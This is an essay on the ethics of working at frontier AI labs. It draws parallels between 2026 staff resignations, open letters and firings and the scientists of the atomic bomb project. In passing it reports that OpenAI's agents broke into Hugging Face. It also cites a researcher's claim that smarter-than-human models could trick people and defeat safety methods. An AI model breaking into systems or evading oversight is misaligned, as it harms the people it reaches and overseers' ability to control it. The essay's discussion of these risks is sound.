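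Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, about two weeks before Coxon resigned. The two had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. According to Hindustan Times, Benton wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines far smarter than people and that "we may not survive this". Unlike Sharma, he stayed in the field, joining METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Someone who leaves a lab for an independent research group probably gives up a lot of money but can keep studying the danger.

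Axios notes that earlier leavers, particularly from Google, had worked for years before they resigned over safety, and had presumably collected their shares. That doesn't make them insincere, since a person can be right about a danger and also want to be paid for her work. But other employees may be waiting for their shares before they resign. A lab could check this in its own records. If resignations cluster just after vesting dates, some employees at any given time have already decided to leave and are staying for the money.

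### "I like money, bro"

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich told him he could take the moral high ground by giving up the shares. Coxon agreed, but said he would donate the money only if he thought it would change anything (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations.

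Mocking him for owning the shares was odd, because they probably made his warnings more believable. He wants governments to slow the AI companies down, so for two months he had been arguing for something that would probably make OpenAI, and his stake in it, worth less.

Some AI enthusiasts think Coxon's resignation was part of a plot to bring in global regulations that would favour the biggest companies. The shares look worse on this theory, because a shareholder in OpenAI would gain if the rules kept smaller competitors out. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, though some of those people quickly spread his message. In any case, he can't profit from the rules once he has given the money away.

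Judging by his first answer to Reich, Coxon wanted the money and also thought badly of where it came from. The money affected what he did with his shares, but it doesn't seem to have softened his opinion of OpenAI. Self-interest can change how people act without changing their beliefs, so the wealth of a lab's staff isn't enough to show that their beliefs are biased.

### How much does money explain?

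Some lab employees would do the same work for far less. The people who told Sun that they hoped to cure all diseases would presumably still hope so on an ordinary salary. People in other fields also risk strangers' lives for very little money. Virologists on academic salaries have altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which might have started a pandemic if the virus had escaped. Curiosity, the wish to be first, or a sincere belief that the research will save lives can be enough to motivate such work.

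Generosity doesn't remove the bias either. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public. They would still keep about $4 billion each on average, so the pledge is little evidence of what they would do for an ordinary wage. More importantly, someone who plans to spend her shares on fighting malaria has a good moral reason to want the price to rise. She may be less likely to notice the effect on her judgment than a colleague who wants the money for himself, because she doesn't think she stands to gain.

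People who leave also have interests. Almost nobody had heard of Coxon in August, and within weeks the heads of Anthropic and Nvidia were discussing his views. Such fame can lead to invitations, donations and jobs, and someone known for warning of a catastrophe would find it embarrassing to change their mind. Those who resign are also a small and unusual group, so their reasons don't tell us much about the colleagues who stayed, many of whom may have weighed the same facts and honestly come to a different conclusion.

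Coxon doesn't seem to have enjoyed the attention much, and he has avoided becoming more certain. He said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, since he might have done more good by staying to work on safety, and that he might go back to a lab. Ten days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told a reporter outside its headquarters that there wasn't enough time left for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

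## Joseph Rotblat and the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944. Unlike Coxon, who told millions of people why he was resigning, Rotblat had to promise not to tell even his colleagues his reasons. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, he was the only scientist to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for moral reasons. He told the story four decades later in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). Many of his colleagues had joined because, like him, they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and in the essay he tried to explain why they stayed after that fear had gone.

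### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

Rotblat realised early in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he describes agonising for months over whether to work on one. In August 1939 he asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, who wouldn't decide for him but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat returned to his research post in Liverpool just before Germany invaded Poland. When Poland fell within weeks, he overcame his scruples and proposed the research to his head of department, James Chadwick.

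Rotblat reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of another could stop him from using it. In a passage reprinted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), Rotblat says his scenario "never envisaged that we should use it", even against Germany. He later thought it foolish to rely on deterrence, because a defeated Hitler would probably have ordered the destruction of London whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

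Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally that was losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned Rotblat about a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat saw that even the Americans were making slow progress, so a German bomb was unlikely. But he stayed several more months because, as the book *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut".

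Late in 1944 Chadwick, who now led the British scientists on the project, told Rotblat that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but Chadwick had given him permission, and he could easily show that the agents had invented conversations. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

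Rotblat later called his argument for joining a "rationalization", but it shows few signs of being one. It depended on a fact about Germany that he couldn't adjust to suit himself, and he left when that fact changed. He still came to judge the argument a bad one, so a reason can be sincere and responsive to evidence without being sound.

Some details of Rotblat's story are doubtful. He told Sherwin he was certain that Chadwick's news came in October 1944. But he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he made his decision because of evidence American investigators had found in Strasbourg, which the Allies didn't capture until late November. In the interview he also remembered Groves calling the defeat of the Soviets one purpose of the bomb, rather than its real purpose. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of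 his account.

Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), also calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" he gave in 1985, "but no less noble", in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. For example, Chadwick saw great advantages in having him back in Liverpool, where nuclear physics needed rebuilding. Rotblat may have left for several reasons, and after forty years of campaigning against nuclear weapons he would naturally have remembered the moral one best.

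### The reasons his colleagues gave

Rotblat learned his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations before he announced he was leaving and long afterwards. The most common reason was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others would have waited until the end of the war, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by defeating Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

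Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is the least reliable part of his account, because he spent less than a year at Los Alamos. Colleagues with doubts also may not have confided in him, especially since agents there followed people and wrote down what they said.

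The best-known description of the curiosity he mentions comes from Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing to decide whether to keep trusting him with secrets, partly because he had opposed an urgent programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1949. Nobody had a workable design until 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He explained at the hearing that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb.

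Oppenheimer was not indifferent to the consequences, though the remark makes him sound that way. In the transcript that Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he says he hoped such weapons would end major total wars, but that the idea of using them on cities "has always bothered me". His doubts were sincere and they persisted, but he stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb when somebody found a good design. There was also a respectable reason to change his mind, since a design that worked for the Americans would work for the Soviet Union too.

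AI researchers feel the same attraction. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023, after leaving Google, that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but no longer did. Curiosity alone doesn't justify imposing a risk on other people, so researchers who defend their work usually talk about its benefits or their rivals instead.

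The scientists who wanted to wait for the test assumed they would still have time to influence the decision afterwards. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. OpenAI's roon assumes something similar in arguing that the company will learn from deployment whether AI has become too dangerous. People still controlled the bomb after the test, but roon's argument depends on people still being able to correct the AI system after it is deployed.

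The hope of saving soldiers' lives resembles the hope that AI will cure diseases, but the two projects endanger different people. The bomb threatened Japanese civilians for the sake of American soldiers, while an AI catastrophe would kill the researchers along with everyone else. This makes it easier to believe that AI researchers mean well towards the people they endanger. The war was already killing soldiers, so their danger was also more certain than AI's cures are.

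Like the virologists who altered bird flu, the scientists at Los Alamos kept working without the prospect of getting rich.

People who left decisions about dangerous work to others had a somewhat better excuse in 1945 than they have now. President Truman, whom voters had elected vice-president in 1944, made the final decision about the bomb, although most of Congress didn't know the project existed. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed left such decisions to customers, and a researcher at a frontier lab leaves them to a chief executive whom the public did not elect.

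Two common defences of working at AI companies are missing from Rotblat's list. None of his colleagues seems to have told him that someone else would do the job, though on such a huge project that was usually true. Nor did they claim to be making the bomb safer for the people it threatened. Hubinger and Nanda say their work reduces the danger from AI, and if they are right, they have a better defence than any Rotblat reported.

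### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The main objections came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) explains that the Chicago scientists had solved most of their problems and had time to discuss what would happen after the war, while those at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the bombs. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, said near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Robinson's colleagues at OpenAI were also too busy with the next launch to do much about bigger changes.

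*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government not to use the atomic bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. The seven scientists argued that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If no agreement was possible, they argued, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw the bomb work, so America should delay that moment while it increased its lead.

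They expected someone to ask why the people who had started the project would now object to using the bomb. They answered that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany would build one.

| Date in 1945 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 May | Germany surrenders |
| 1 June | The committee advising the president recommends using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible |
| 11 June | Franck and his colleagues propose a demonstration |
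| 16 June | A panel of four senior scientists supports military use |
| 3 July | Leo Szilard writes the first version of his petition |
| 16 July | The test succeeds |
| 17 July | Szilard and 69 others sign the final version |
| 6 and 9 August | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The report therefore came ten days after the committee made its recommendation. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, with a covering note that Byers thinks he meant to weaken its effect. Compton also served with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on the scientific panel that concluded there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". When the army later released the report, a censor had inked out or changed several sentences.

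Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had helped persuade President Roosevelt to pursue the atomic bomb. In the first version of his petition, he asked the United States to rule out using it at that stage of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed. He then softened the request to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked that America announce its peace terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. The new version attracted only 11 more signatures.

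Compton and another official passed the petition up to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Meanwhile, Groves had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard.

Szilard wrote in a covering letter that people blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent about Nazi crimes, although they could have been killed for protesting. The project's scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. Someone at an AI company who can find another job the same week risks even less.

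Secrecy made it much harder for the Chicago scientists to act on their doubts than it is for AI researchers. The physicist John Simpson recalled that he and other young scientists didn't know their senior colleagues were worried too. The army had told the younger ones to discuss such matters only in groups of two or three. Hubinger could publish his fears where anyone at another lab could read them. AI researchers may have to keep trade secrets, but they can't say they didn't know respected colleagues were afraid.

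### William Saunders's rules for people in a race

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, and sometimes dreamed about what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. *Principles for the AGI Race*, which he published in 2024 after resigning, sets out eight principles for people in his position. He hopes he would have left like Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition. But he doesn't trust people to judge each decision on its merits when colleagues and conflicts of interest influence them, so he wants rules that limit the damage if they judge wrongly.

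He defines a lab as racing if it does something it would otherwise consider harmful because it thinks the world will be better off if it wins. His main rules for a race are to decide in advance when to stop, keep checking how close the rivals are, weigh how bad it would be if they won, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. An AI company could stop without dismissing its researchers by moving them from making models more capable to making existing ones more reliable.

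The bomb project shows why he wants people to write down the stopping condition. Byers quotes a note by Groves about a March 1945 meeting at which Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Groves also worried that holding back would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The project had never been formally committed to ending when the German threat did, so nobody had to announce that its purpose had changed.

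The rule about checking on rivals is also sensible, but it won't always give people a reason to stop. The Franck Report says that scientists feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, months after Chadwick had reassured Rotblat. Better information might have led more of them to leave. AI researchers already have better information because they can test their rivals' published models, but those tests show that the race is close. They therefore can't count on learning, as Rotblat did, that their competitor has given up. The harder question for them is how much worse it would be if another lab won.

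Saunders would probably have opposed the first bomb test if it had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world, which today would mean 8.2 million expected deaths. He also says that expected benefits should greatly exceed the risks, perhaps by a factor of ten, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. By that standard, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would require benefits worth as much as saving everyone now alive.

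Physicists at Los Alamos did consider a risk of this kind, that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Saunders wrote that their calculations had ruled it out beyond reasonable doubt. According to a correction below his essay, Fermi and others kept checking until the day of the test. The physicists could at least calculate the risk from known physics, while AI researchers have no comparable theory, so their estimates are closer to informed guesses.

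Saunders had some success raising objections while he was still at OpenAI. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model in the most dangerous category, "Critical". A senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a model. He and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release models in the top two categories unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed. The chief executive still had the final say on whether a model was safe enough. Saunders eventually lost confidence in the leadership. He tells people who can no longer uphold their principles that leaving is the safest default.

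### Were those who stayed right?

Some scientists had good reasons to stay after December 1944. Most hadn't heard Chadwick's news, and a physicist who still feared a German bomb had no reason to leave as Rotblat did. After Germany surrendered, the war with Japan continued. The Allies planned to invade Japan on 1 November 1945 and expected enormous losses, and large numbers of people were dying every month in the countries Japan occupied.

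Historians still disagree about whether the bombs were necessary. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November 1945 even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Even if that is right, the war might have lasted another eleven weeks, with more deaths from bombing, hunger and Japan's occupation of other countries. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic bombings, so it is hard to know how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

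Some people also thought that using the bomb would prevent a worse war later. Teller, who declined to sign Szilard's petition, told Szilard that using it in combat might be the best way to convince the public that the next war would be fatal. The memory of Hiroshima may be one reason no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and luck may be another. But the arms race that Franck's group predicted followed.

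The case for staying at Los Alamos depends heavily on the war, so it doesn't transfer easily to AI companies. Scientists who expected the army to drop the bomb on a city also had to argue that the war justified a graver kind of harm, because they were practically certain that the bomb would kill civilians. An AI researcher who fears an accident is at most reckless, though the accident could kill far more people than the two bombs, which killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000.

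In this respect the AI researcher is more like Rotblat in 1939, who started work on a bomb he hoped nobody would ever use. His good intentions had no influence on what Groves and the government did with it. He came to see the work as a mistake, but at the end of his essay he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

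## When staff object together: a model and the open letter of July 2026

Rotblat left Los Alamos alone, and Groves delayed Szilard's petition until it was too late to matter. An engineer who complains alone at an AI company can't expect to achieve much more. But no company can yet train a frontier model without its researchers, so they could stop the training if enough of them refused together. If nearly all of them would hate to see a catastrophe, there must be a reason they haven't refused.

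### How a company can take a risk its staff would refuse

Vojta Kovařík, who works on game theory and AI safety, has argued that a company could gamble with the world even if every employee would rather it didn't. He starts by noting that a company is worth nothing whether it goes bankrupt or the world ends, so someone who looked only at its finances would consider the two outcomes equally bad.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can either race, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world, or go slowly, with an 11 per cent chance of bankruptcy. (The figures are invented.) Shareholders would lose an expected $100 billion if the lab races and $110 billion if it goes slowly, so racing is better for them financially. But racing would also kill an expected 820 million people, whom this calculation leaves out, and almost any employee would choose the risk of bankruptcy instead.

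Kovařík lists several ways the company might race anyway. Managers can pay people enough to overcome their reluctance, or hire people who doubt the danger or are too shy to object. They can confine alarming information to one small team and replace its members before they make friends elsewhere in the company. And an employee who refuses a task by herself may lose her job, even if all her colleagues secretly wanted to refuse too.

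Nobody has to plan this. Companies copy what has worked for their successful competitors, and members of a safety team may gradually leave because the team is underfunded. Kovařík offers the list to show that such a company could exist, not to describe a real one, and he accepts that other pressures inside a lab favour caution. But if he is right, a company could do more harm than any organisation in history even if everyone who works there is decent.

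The OpenAI employee leogao agreed with part of this, saying that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often find it stressful and leave. But leogao thought most of them left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Before October 2026, leogao knew of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such fears, and considered even that case complicated.

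For everyone else, leogao wrote, "their job is just a job". The average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones, and people at OpenAI also care about their pay, their colleagues and their children. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, even if nobody left, three-quarters of the staff would have joined within the past two years. Leogao described newcomers from Google and Amazon who kept their old employers' habits and gathered in "googletowns" and "amazontowns".

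Others in the discussion found this hard to accept, because a drone doesn't threaten to kill the person who works on it. One of them also argued that if a company discourages worried people from applying and sidelines those who join anyway, it has filtered them out, whatever its managers intended. That seems right, and it means leogao's account supports Kovařík's argument more than it rebuts it. But Kovařík's argument is hard to disprove, because if a lab has no policy of rejecting worried applicants, a critic can always blame something vaguer, such as interviewers who look for "culture fit".

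Kovařík concedes that Richard Ngo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, gave good reasons to think Kovařík had framed the problem badly. He recommends Ngo's essay on coups and revolutions, *Power Lies Trembling*. Ngo emphasises how much power depends on what people expect of one another. For example, a soldier obeys the general he thinks the other soldiers will obey. Employees deciding whether to object may also act on what they expect their colleagues to do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such decisions mathematically in 1978.

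### The person who goes second

In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. A newspaper would describe the original crowd as a mob and this one as respectable citizens watching a vandal, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. We can therefore infer very little from a crowd's silence about what its members want.

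The jump can also occur when the thresholds are less evenly spaced. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12, about four people in 100 act. Raising the standard deviation to 13 leads nearly everyone to act.

An employee's threshold might reflect her fear of dismissal, doubts about her own judgment, or reluctance to embarrass a manager. The table shows ten hypothetical engineers with thresholds from 0 to 9, all of whom think a launch is unsafe.

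| What happens | How many object |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone can see who has objected | 10 |
| The engineer who needed one other person now needs two | 1 |
| The engineer who would have gone first has already resigned | 0 |
| They work in two teams that never hear from each other, one with thresholds 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the other with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 1 |
| One engineer again needs two others instead of one, but they all sign a letter that stays private until it has ten names | 10 |

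In the model, the resignation keeps the other nine employees from speaking up, even though nobody has been punished. Separating the teams suppresses objections nearly as much, without changing anyone's opinion. A letter can overcome the problem because nobody has to object first.

Staff at Google and OpenAI seem to have understood this when hundreds of them signed an earlier letter in 2026 asking for limits on military AI. The Department of War was reportedly offering their employers a deal that Anthropic had rejected. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers accused officials of playing the companies off against each other and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

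Obedience experiments fit the model to some extent. Two colleagues who refused to go on persuaded most of Milgram's participants to stop, whereas one early objector made little difference in Burger's, as if many people had a threshold of two. But some people have no threshold, because they don't share the objection. Colleagues also don't all count equally, since a head of research who objects will probably influence more people than ten strangers would.

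### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown.

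The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, with a neutral party checking that every company complied. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). In a copy of the list made that evening, akrolsmir counted 267 who withheld their names, nearly a quarter (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Hubinger, Nanda, Phuong and Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and several people who work on pretraining,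 so the concern wasn't confined to safety teams.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who named each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |
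| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2 per cent |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are often out of date. The Google figure probably overstates DeepMind's share, since the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind, while some signatories work elsewhere in Google.

OpenAI's staff have acted together in far greater numbers before. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 95 per cent signed a petition to bring him back, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman, in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Microsoft promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave, which made signing much safer. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a mass departure with ending the crisis. Staff had no such obvious personal stake in the July letter, and 3.3 per cent signed it.

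The other 96.7 per cent didn't necessarily disagree. Some may not have seen the letter, and others may have thought it too weak. But if many had only been waiting for others to sign first, they should have signed once 1,134 signatures were published. By the next day the total had risen by 90, or 8 per cent. One day is a short test, and the organisers may already have reached most of the people likely to sign. Still, the small rise seems to fit leogao's explanation better than Granovetter's, because it suggests that most of those who hadn't signed were not just waiting for others to go first.

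The letter is also a poor test of whether staff would defy their employers, because their employers approved of it. Anthropic announced its support and its chief executive signed, so its engineers needed little courage to sign too. OpenAI endorsed the aim. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

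Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who posts as leogao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### The group chats

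Employees were less guarded in private. The New York Times spoke to a dozen AI workers for a report carried by the Irish Times. Nine of them said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed the companies were building AI too quickly. When Coxon resigned in September, one Anthropic employee wrote to the others that "Jacob took the group chat public", and called it a good thing.

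Six of the dozen said workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But the companies feared that an agreement among themselves might break competition law.

Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Others wanted something more lasting and formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition two days after Coxon resigned. She said that people wondering whether to leave should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

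Mowshowitz, in thezvi, calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once others do. The events of September fit Granovetter's model better than those of July, because the private messages show that many people already agreed with Coxon before he spoke. Sharma had resigned from Anthropic in February with a similar warning, and nothing comparable followed. But the Hugging Face attack had frightened people in the meantime, so those who spoke out in September may have been reacting to the attack rather than to one another.

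Employees were still worried in November, when Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether unreleased models were too powerful to release, and some wanted development to stop immediately. Several feared that executives were out of touch with the danger and would put profit first. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then fail. If so, restricting such a model to internal use would keep the public from misusing it but wouldn't protect them from the model itself.

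The employees in these reports talked, signed letters and lobbied their managers, but then went back to building AI instead of refusing to work.

### Accepting responsibility, or passing it on

The signatories of the July letter could be avoiding responsibility. They said their work might become impossible to control and asked the government to prepare for that, but didn't promise to do anything differently themselves. This resembles what Bandura calls displacement of responsibility.

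Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where people have studied the danger of superintelligence since long before the labs existed. He thought the letter was far too soft. Its opening sentence describes a dramatically better future that is "not guaranteed". Soares says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, people would close it immediately rather than begin by praising the better commutes it might bring.

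The best answer to Soares is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. A fishing crew in that position can sensibly ask for quotas and keep fishing until the government sets them, because if it stopped alone it would lose its income and hardly help the fish.

But the crew's excuse is partly that they need the money. Whether the excuse also works for an employee who cares only about the danger depends on what would happen if her lab alone slowed down. The percentages below are invented chances of catastrophe.

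| What the labs do | If the rival is about as careful | If the rival is much more careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 10 | 10 |
| Only her lab slows down | 9 | 11 |
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |

She is right to ask for an international agreement in either case, because it gives by far the lowest risk, 4 per cent. But if the rival is about as careful as her lab, the lab would also make everyone safer by slowing down alone. That would cut the risk by one percentage point, or 82 million expected deaths, and the only reason not to do it is what the company would lose. If the rival is much more careless, she can say that continuing is the responsible choice until everyone stops. The prisoner's dilemma alone is therefore not a justification for racing, though it explains why companies do it.

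A signatory who asks the government for help can also press her employer to do what it could do alone. Mowshowitz thinks the labs should move people from capabilities work to safety, and that they might sell more as a result because customers would trust the models more. A signatory who fights for that accepts some of the responsibility she would mostly pass on to the government by signing and then waiting for it to act.

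Dean Ball, another signatory, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote that it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for slowing down. That word fits a government that hasn't thought about the risk. The signatories have thought about it, so under the Code they are "reckless" if their reasons for continuing turn out to be bad.

The companies' political activity makes their endorsements harder to take at face value. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn. The commerce secretary could have halted a model's training only by proving to a single court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin thinks the draft would also have stopped states from ordering a halt themselves, if Anthropic had finished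 the clause as it apparently intended. He sees a respectable motive, since officials hostile to Anthropic could abuse a power that was easier to use. After an outcry, the company said it would rewrite the part about the states. But such strict limits are hard to reconcile with asking the government for a way to halt training.

Most of the staff who signed in July presumably had nothing to do with the draft. Wiblin urged those who disliked it to say so inside the company, where they had more influence than he did.

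### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had spoken openly about the dangers of AI in September. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

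OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, relays a more detailed account from The Wall Street Journal. In September an article described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. The company looked for the source of the leak and came to suspect the three of telling Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, about its internal designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

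The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak said managers told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. He was the company's technical contact for that investigation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, and he said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

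On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't say what it was. They insisted that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express prints their full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

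Nobody has shown that the dismissals were retaliation. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. That suspicion is reasonable, but people can break a policy in different ways, and an employer may have legal reasons to keep an investigation private. Many other OpenAI employees have criticised the company just as openly and still work there. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by showing its evidence to an independent person both sides trust.

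The firings could silence people even if OpenAI's account is true. A colleague who doesn't know what the three researchers did wrong can't tell what she must avoid, so she may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether. In Granovetter's terms, her threshold has gone up. The three researchers warned of this effect.

### What protects people who speak out

Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so employees depend on specific legal exceptions for protection. The California law that protected some of Coxon's colleagues, but probably not a pretraining researcher, also covers reports to certain people within the company. It requires the largest developers to give the staff it protects an anonymous way to report internally. An older California law covers any employee who reports something she reasonably believes is illegal. But a lab can take a frightening risk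 without breaking any law, and neither law gives someone like Balesni a general right to share company information with a researcher elsewhere.

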